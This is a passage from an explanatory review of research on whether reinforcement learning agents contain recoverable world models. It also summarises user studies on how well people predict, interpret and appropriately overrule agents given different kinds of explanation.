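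The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

An explainer can recover the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it attempts. Suppose the delivery robot could accept such goals. The explainer tells it to try the bridge ten times and achieve one of two results, finding it closed at most r times or more than r times. Each option starts with a different action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice.

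If the bridge is closed with probability 0.1, the chance of no closures in ten trips is 35%, so with r = 0 a perfect robot would choose "more than 0". The chance of at most one closure is 74%, so with r = 1 it would switch to "at most 1". If the bridge were closed with probability 0.4, it would switch only at r = 4. The explainer can therefore infer the probability from the value of r at which the robot switches, without having the robot state it or looking inside the robot. A switch at 1 implies a probability between about 0.07 and 0.16, and a switch at 4 implies one between about 0.36 and 0.45.

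More trials narrow the range. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. For an agent with δ = 0, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if P = 0.1 | Largest error if P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.134 | 0.0141 |
| 101 | 0.042 | 0.0045 |
| 1,001 | 0.013 | 0.0014 |

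Goals must be about 100 times as deep to cut the error to a tenth. A less competent agent needs deeper goals for the same guarantee, about ten times as deep if δ is 0.9. The last column matters most for safety. For an event that happens once in 1,000 trips, the possible error is larger than the probability itself even at a depth of 1,001, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without encoding anything useful about the event.

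The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic and prove that even a perfect one need not encode any transition probabilities that an explainer could recover. To reach a state in one step, an agent only has to pick the action most likely to lead there, which it can do without encoding how likely that is.

The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. Average competence may therefore be enough to recover a model in simple environments, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

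*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, as long as δ is below one half. But it requires the goals to refer to the environment's true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looks the same could succeed without encoding any model.

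*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the competence assumption can't hold at every depth for an imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some deeper goal. An explainer therefore can't keep increasing the goal depth n to get a more and more accurate model from such an agent. The paper proposes testing one transition at a time instead, with goals that depend only on that transition. For an event with probability 0.1, a depth of 100 and a δ of 0.05, this limits the error to about 0.01, compared with 0.04 under the original theorem.

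Their test needs the true probability that the bridge is closed as an input, so it can only check whether the robot's choices fit a frequency the assessor already knows. That would suit a logistics manager who knows how often her roads close, and she could limit the test to the few transitions a delivery depends on.

### One goal or many

The theorem does not contradict the argument about value ambiguity, because the two assume that the explainer has different information. Yau and colleagues start with values for a single reward function, while Richens and colleagues start with a policy that responds to many goals. The explainer learns another fact about the same transition probabilities from each new goal.

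Suppose the robot had also learned a second set of values for frozen deliveries, for which a closed bridge is worth 0. In that set, the bridge's value would be 9.0 under belief A and 6.0 under belief B, so the assessor could recover the probability of closure exactly. Each extra value function narrows the set of possible models, as in value equivalence.

The theorem does not apply to many agents. The delivery robot has one reward function, so it can't be given another goal, such as finding the bridge closed twice. The Sokoban agent also has a fixed aim, and its puzzles violate another assumption because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved back out. The discovery of a plan inside it is therefore separate from the theorem.

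The theorem also does not show that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it. In Cifuentes's proof for partly hidden environments, the agent makes one informed choice at the start, which reveals a probability, and then moves at random without doing anything that resembles a search.

A further difficulty for an assessor looking for faults is that the theorem assumes the agent performs well, and concludes that the recovered model is close to the truth. If the robot acted as though the bridge were closed four times in ten when the real figure was one in ten, it would choose badly and might no longer meet the assumption. Richens and colleagues offer an alternative in which the agent need only act consistently with its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its errors. This is closer to what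 the assessor wants, but it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

### Editing the scene and watching the value

A simpler method is to change one detail of a situation and see how this affects the agent's value estimate. Naderi, Akherati and Chen's *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this with an agent that plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 with each change in health. It has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of a state.

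The researchers tested whether the critic's values followed the rules of the game. A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, for example. They took states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made versions without the diamond, without the pickaxe and without either. If the critic had learned the rule, they reasoned, it should give the highest value to the version with both. The other tests followed the same pattern:

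| Expected result | Cases tested | Cases that matched |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond and an iron pickaxe together give the highest value | 3,483 | 96% |
| Iron and a stone pickaxe together give the highest value | 6,567 | 88% |
| A ripe plant gives a higher value than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99% |
| Nearby water adds most value when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82% |
| A nearby cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83% |
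| Items from late in the game lower the value of both early and late scenes | 10,000 | 89% |

These rates are well above chance, which would be 25% for the diamond test and 50% for the plant test. They show that the critic responds to combinations of objects, because a critic that had only linked diamonds with reward would have failed the diamond test.

The tests show which features affect the value, but they don't recover a transition function, so they don't establish Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that the value function contains an implicit world model. The agent often earned a point soon after it faced a diamond while holding an iron pickaxe. A critic could learn to give that combination a high value without predicting any later state, just as the delivery robot learned a value of 9.2 without a probability of closure.

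The last row of the table shows a pattern that complicates the other tests. The critic seems to use the agent's possessions to estimate how many rewards remain, so adding a useful tool to a scene can lower the scene's value. The critic typically gave a lower value to a scene with stone and the wooden pickaxe needed to collect it than to one with stone and no pickaxe. An assessor who saw this might wrongly conclude that the critic had not learned what the pickaxe is for.

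The study has other limits. The researchers replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the change was not neutral. They used one trained agent and could test only for rules they already knew. The critic guides the actor during training but doesn't choose the agent's actions, so a fact that affects the critic's values may not affect the actor's choice.

The critic's values did help explain why the agent walked into lava and died in 69% of 10,000 games. Just before these deaths, the value was negative 72% of the time, meaning that the critic predicted more loss than gain from carrying on. The agent lost points when its health dropped but not when it died in lava. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent did much better at the two hardest achievements. Anyone watching the games would have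 noticed the deaths, but the negative values pointed to the flaw in the rewards.

### What an assessor could do with a read-out

Nobody appears to have tested any of these read-outs on people. The researchers checked them against equations, later behaviour or the rules of a game, and none of the papers reports whether seeing a belief map, a decoded plan or an edited scene helped an assessor understand the agent.

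Most assessors would also struggle to get the necessary access. The delivery robot's maker would have to record the belief map during training and provide the network's activations for a probe. The either-or test works without access to the network, but only on a robot that accepts unusual goals. Editing scenes requires the critic, which the maker could leave out of the finished product because the actor can work without it.

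The Sokoban arrows probably come closest to something an assessor could use. They show specific events that she can check within a few moves, and the interventions give good evidence that the agent acts on them. But the cause of a wrong arrow is unclear. Bush and colleagues found that decoded plans often contained mistakes, and suspect that many were options the agent was still considering. The probe could also have introduced a mistake, just as the decoder could have introduced mistakes in MuZero's decoded pictures.

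The interventions could be a good way to test the arrows with people. Researchers could make the agent prefer the long route in some levels, then ask participants to predict its next pushes and say whether anything had gone wrong with its plan. Half the participants would see the arrows and half would see only the board. The researchers could score the answers because they would have caused the fault themselves.

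## What assessors predict, and what they read into an agent

Only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in one survey included user studies, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), which cites the survey. Such studies measure understanding in different ways, and an explanation that does well on one measure can do badly on another. People's own ideas about how agents decide also affect what they take from any explanation.

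### Four measures of understanding

The most common test is next-action prediction, in which participants say what the agent will do next. In goal identification, they say what it is trying to achieve. Both tests have correct answers. Researchers can also ask participants to describe in their own words how the agent works, but must then score the descriptions. In a self-report, participants rate how well they understood.

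Most of these measures are poor at showing whether someone knows what an agent expects. Suppose an assessor has to say whether a planning delivery robot holds belief A (the bridge is rarely closed, but a closure is costly) or belief B (it is often closed, but a closure costs little):

| Measure | Question | Does the correct answer depend on the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the robot go? | No, it takes the bridge either way |
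| Next action after a change | Which way will it go with frozen food? | Yes |
| Goal | What is it trying to achieve? | No, it is trying to deliver parcels either way |
| Free description | How does it decide? | Yes, but people may not mention closures |
| Self-report | How well do you understand it? | There is no correct answer |

A participant could get every ordinary prediction right while badly misjudging how often the robot expects closures to happen. A model-based explanation mainly adds information about such expectations, so a study that relies on ordinary predictions may well underrate the explanation.

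Single predictions also miss patterns that appear only over many decisions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. No single choice looks wrong, and someone who noticed the problem still couldn't predict which query would trigger it next.

Free descriptions can capture such things, but they are hard to score. In Study One, Dodge and colleagues sorted participants' remarks using Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level teaching scale that runs from remembering facts to creating new ideas. Participants reached the fifth level, evaluating, and all but one of those the researchers classified also reached the sixth. But the levels describe the kind of thinking in a remark, and a person can evaluate an agent fluently based on a false idea about it.

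### Partial credit for wrong predictions

The simplest way to score a prediction is to mark it right or wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that this loses more information as the number of possible actions grows. Someone who names the agent's second choice gets the same mark as someone who names its worst. Researchers can miss a real difference between explanations if every group scores near zero because hardly anyone is exactly right (a floor effect), or near the maximum because nearly everyone is (a ceiling effect).

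Their remedy is to give partial credit based on the agent's own values. Loss in value (LV) is how much lower the agent rates the predicted action than the one it took. Loss in rank (LR) is how many places lower the predicted action comes in the agent's ranking:

LV = V(â) − V(aᵢ)

LR = R(aᵢ) − R(â)

Here â is the action the agent took, aᵢ is participant i's prediction, V is the agent's value for an action, and R is the action's rank, where 1 is the best.

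Two wrong predictions can be equally bad by rank but not by loss in value. At one decision in the experiment, the agent's top two options had values of 0.2118 and 0.2009, and at another they had values of 0.2438 and 0.2011. An assessor who predicts the second option is off by one place in both cases, but the loss in value is 0.0109 in the first and 0.0427 in the second. The agent came much closer to choosing the second option in the first case, so predicting it there was a more reasonable mistake.

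Koujalgi and colleagues also propose a score for whole groups. They rank the options by how many people predicted each one, then measure how much this ranking overlaps with the agent's, giving more weight to the top places. An existing overlap formula gave 0.57 to a group that was entirely right and 0.65 to a group in which some people were wrong. They changed the formula so that the group that was entirely right scored 1.

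They tested these measures on 86 people who did not study computer science. The agent played the version of noughts and crosses used in the study of damaged agents. Seven groups saw one, two or all three of that study's charts of the agent's scores, and an eighth saw no charts. After watching the agent play three games, participants predicted four of its moves.

| Prediction | Exactly right, out of 86 | Most common answer |
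|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Answers varied widely |
| Second | 3 | 62% chose the same wrong square |
| Third | 3 | 44% chose the same wrong square |
| Fourth | 80 | The winning move, which was correct |

(For the fourth prediction, the paper also gives a figure of 89.5%, which would be 77 people.)

The groups did not differ significantly under right-or-wrong scoring. Partial credit did not help much to distinguish them on the last three predictions. The popular wrong squares in the second and third were ones the agent also rated highly, so most people now got nearly full marks, replacing a floor effect with a ceiling effect. Koujalgi and colleagues point out that no measure can separate groups whose members all give the same answer.

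The only significant result (p = 0.042) was on the first prediction, where people who saw one particular pair of charts did worse than people who saw none. The squares they chose were on average 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for the group without charts. But the group that saw the same pair plus the third chart averaged only 6.8, so the pair itself probably didn't cause the worse predictions. If the charts made no difference, four independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 16% of the time.

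Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored the 4-Towers experiment, where the original analysis had found that reward bars and saliency maps did not consistently improve predictions. Participants had only four options, but the new measures can matter even then. At the first decision point, the agent's values were 31, −28, −284 and −313, so predicting the second-best action gave a loss of value of 59, and predicting the third-best gave a loss of 315. The groups still did not differ significantly in loss of rank (p = 0.59) or loss of value (p = 0.87), so crude scoring was probably not the reason for the original result.

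Neither experiment included an explanation with predicted states; all the explanations were based on the agent's scores or values. The measures would also work for a planning agent, since it assigns values to actions too. But they only grade wrong answers more finely, so a correct guess from habit still gets full marks.

### Recognising an agent's goal

An agent learns to maximise reward over a whole task, so Towers and colleagues argue that researchers should also test whether people can identify its goal. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. All the agents were model-free and chose actions by their Q-values.

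The researchers recruited 100 people online for what appears to be the survey in Towers's thesis. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each by choosing one of the four goals. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What it shows | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | Recorded behaviour and its results | 53.0% | 3.56 |
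| Summary of expected rewards | The agent's values for each of the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | Behaviour | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most affect the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants beat guessing for every goal only when they saw the video. With reward summaries, they did well on one goal, losing a life, which they identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they needed only to notice the minus signs. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. With descriptions of the next action, they were best at recognising survival (46.5%), but they also chose survival more than any other answer, so that score may partly reflect an assumption that agents want to live. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

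Participants were far too confident. With the three weaker explanations, they felt confident or very confident about 588 of their 1,200 answers, but only about 29% of those 588 were right. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation were no better a guide to their accuracy. They said they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right about half as often with the description.

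None of the four explanations shows a state that the agent predicted. The video comes closest because it shows events that might follow, but those events happened in an earlier game and the agent did not use them to choose its action. The video did better than the other explanations, which suggests that people find events easier to interpret than numbers or highlighted pixels. This is mildly encouraging for model-based explanations. However, a video of an agent chasing ghosts almost reveals the agent's goal. Towers also helped develop the two methods that did best, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the study.

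### Liking one format and predicting better with another

People's preferences can also be misleading when every explanation has the same content. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) explained a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway to 231 people recruited online. The car followed a small set of rules, which they presented in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, simplified text with indentation, or a short program.

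Unlike a search tree, a decision tree branches on conditions in the present situation, and each branch ends in an action. All four formats showed participants which action the car takes in which situation, but not values, outcomes or predicted states. Fidelity was the same for all four because the car followed these rules.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips and chose the car's next few actions from five options, rating their confidence each time. Finally, they answered the same four questions again with an explanation in front of them. Their score was the improvement between the two rounds, weighted by confidence:

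score = Σ cₐ,ᵢ δₐ,ᵢ − Σ c_b,ᵢ δ_b,ᵢ

For each question i, δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The subscript b means before the explanation, and a means after it. A participant who switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and was very confident (0.8) both times, would gain 1.6 points on that question. Scores could range from −8 to 8.

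In the researchers' regression model, people with the decision tree got about 1.1 more of the four questions right than people with the plain text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. They also scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified-text group. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. People with the program also scored higher than the simplified-text group, by 1.4 points, but participants rated the program lower than the simplified text for usefulness and ease of use, and one called it "functionally useless".

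The best format may depend on the assessor's experience of computer science. The texts did worse relative to the tree and the program as that experience increased, though only 46 participants reported having any. Half of the videos ended in a crash, and seeing one worsened people's attitude to the car but did not affect their scores. None of the formats significantly changed people's trust in the car.

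None of these explanations contained predictions, so the study can't show whether predicted states help, but it does show that changing the format alone can add more than one correct answer for every four questions. Researchers who compare a diagram of predicted states with a paragraph about values could therefore easily mistake an effect of format for an effect of content. Study Two largely avoided this problem by using the same visual style for both groups. The test of Experiential Explanations did not, since it compared sentences against numbers and a heatmap.

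### Seeing plans in habits

People start to explain an agent to themselves as soon as they see it move. Psychologists call the ability to attribute thoughts and intentions to others "theory of mind". According to *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review of research on how people and machines interpret behaviour, several studies show that people attribute plans and goals to the agents they watch and can predict what those agents will do next.

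Much of what people do is habitual, in that it depends on what brought rewards in the past rather than on a plan. Theories of how we understand each other, however, usually assume that we treat other people as rational planners. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) asked whether people also recognise habits. Habits differ from plans much as model-free agents differ from planning agents, so an assessor who could recognise human habits might find it easier to understand a Q-learning robot.

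*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (2025) cites Gershman and colleagues as part of the evidence that people are sensitive to when others may be following habits, which work more like a look-up table than a plan. This is somewhat encouraging, but habits are probably easier to recognise in a person than in an artificial agent. If a colleague drives to her old office on the first day of a new job, people can see what went wrong because they have done something similar. The delivery robot's behaviour gives no such clue while its surroundings stay the same.

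In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer from watching agents that are still learning. They first interviewed nine people about a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake. They then showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, both trained with model-free methods. One learned to clean a room using Q-learning, and the other learned to push a box of medicine across a table using an actor-critic method. After each of six videos, participants wrote about the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned, which gave 816 answers in total.

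Many participants described the decisions as random, as trial and error, or as repeating moves that had worked before. These are reasonable descriptions of a model-free agent in training. Others thought the robots were planning ahead. One wrote that the robot was "calculating the right path where the dirt is", and another that it had divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them. An interviewee thought the agent on the lake wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its rewards did not encode safety.

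As the robots improved, participants almost stopped saying that the robots lacked knowledge. They were partly right, since a trained agent contains more information about which moves bring reward. But an agent can also improve by storing better values, without mapping the room or calculating a path.

The study probably overstates how often people would come up with such ideas unprompted. Asking what goals or knowledge a robot has implies that it has some, and the interviewers even asked what was going on in the agent's brain. The researchers also didn't score the answers for accuracy or show anyone an explanation, so we can't tell from the results whether an explanation would have corrected mistaken answers.

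### Reading past the end of the tree

Assessors who see an agent's predicted future can read its expectations instead of imagining them, but some still imagine more. Dodge and colleagues found this among several participants in Study One, which used drawings of the Tug of War agent's search tree. One said, "I feel certain that the friendly's trying to destroy the bottom nexus". Another thought the agent had been building up its troops in the bottom lane from the beginning. Both inferred a long-term plan, but the agent searched only two rounds ahead in a game that lasted 22.

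The agent may still have favoured the bottom lane throughout. Its leaf evaluation covers the rest of the game, so it could give high values to the same kind of position round after round. An observer would see steady progress towards one target, although the agent chose each purchase afresh and was not committed to any target. If the values shifted, it could abandon the bottom lane at once.

Study One can't show that the tree caused this mistake, because every participant saw the tree and the remark about troop numbers could have come from watching the game. The participant who felt certain about the bottom nexus also made a comment that the researchers used as an example of the highest level of Bloom's taxonomy, so the same person can make sophisticated comments and be overconfident. Another participant complained that being unable to see a strategy led to less informed assumptions about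 future decisions.

The two kinds of explanation therefore carry opposite risks. With a model-free explanation, an assessor may think the agent plans when it doesn't. Suppose the delivery robot always avoids the market square at noon. She may think it predicts a crowd, when it has only learned a low value for the square at that hour. If the market moves to another square, she will expect the robot to avoid the new one. But a model-free robot will drive into the crowd and keep avoiding the old, empty square, at least until it has learned new values.

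A model-based explanation shows a real plan, but the plan can be shorter than the assessor thinks. Suppose the robot's tree ends at the far side of the bridge, where the leaf evaluation gives a value of 10. The assessor can see that the robot has predicted the crossing, and may assume that it has also predicted the rest of the trip. If the customer's street has been dug up since the robot learned its values, the 10 is out of date, and she can't tell that from the tree.

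Both mistakes are hard to notice. An imagined plan contains no explicit predictions that could fail, and it may fit the agent's behaviour for months. When people overextend a plan, they give it undeserved credit each time one of the short predictions comes true. As the market example suggests, researchers could test for the first mistake by changing something the agent hasn't learned about and asking people what it will do. To test for the second, they could ask people what the agent expects five rounds from now and include "it has not predicted that far" among the answers. A designer could also mark where the agent's search ends and label the value there as an estimate.

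### Following good advice and overruling bad advice

Understanding an agent better is useful to an assessor if it helps her rely on the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) summarises and reanalyses two experiments with a simulated scouting robot that provide some of the best evidence on this. The robot entered a series of buildings ahead of the participant, checked for danger with its sensors and advised whether to put on protective gear. The gear always worked, but using it took extra time. Participants who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game.

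The robot in the first experiment used a planning method that keeps track of how likely each possible situation is. One version always gave correct advice, while another had a faulty camera and was right 80% of the time. Some participants received only the advice, while others also saw how confident the robot was or what its sensors had detected. Among people who worked with the faulty robot, those who received better explanations made better decisions. People who worked with the perfect robot rated it more highly but did not necessarily make better decisions, even though they only had to follow its advice.

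The second experiment used a model-free robot and 45 buildings. One group received only the robot's advice, a second also read which sensor readings had led to it, and a third read all of this plus what the robot had learned from its last result. The third group followed the advice significantly more often than the other two and made significantly more correct decisions. The increase in compliance seems to have come mainly from cases when the robot advised against wearing the gear.

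More correct decisions do not prove better judgement, however. If a robot is usually right, people will make fewer mistakes simply by obeying it more. The figures below are for a robot that is right 80% of the time:

| Participant | Follows correct advice | Overrules wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows three-quarters of all advice at random | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Follows all advice | 100% | 0% | 80% |
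| Tries to judge each case | 90% | 50% | 82% |

An explanation that made the first participant act like the second would raise correct decisions by 15 percentage points, but it would also remove any protection against the robot's mistakes. Gurney and colleagues' summary of the second experiment does not give separate rates for correct and incorrect advice, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

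Some of it plausibly did. In one sample message, the robot says that its last estimate was wrong and that it will give the same advice if it gets the same readings again. The participant can tell from this when to expect the next mistake. An explainer can read this prediction about the robot's own advice directly from a model-free policy, without a transition model.

Neither experiment compared model-free with model-based explanations. Although the robot in the first experiment planned, its messages described the danger it had detected in a building, not the outcomes it predicted for each choice. We therefore don't know whether showing predicted states would make people better at overruling an agent.

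Asking people about an agent afterwards is not a good substitute for measuring what they do. Every participant with the same version of the scouting robot received the same scripted sequence of correct and incorrect advice, so differences in their results came from their own decisions. Yet in the first experiment, people who chose correctly more often rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity, after Gurney and colleagues controlled for the robot's version and how often people followed its advice. Each additional correct choice, out of 24, was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale. Gurney and colleagues suspect that people credited or blamed the robot for their own decisions, though more attentive people may both choose better and give higher ratings.
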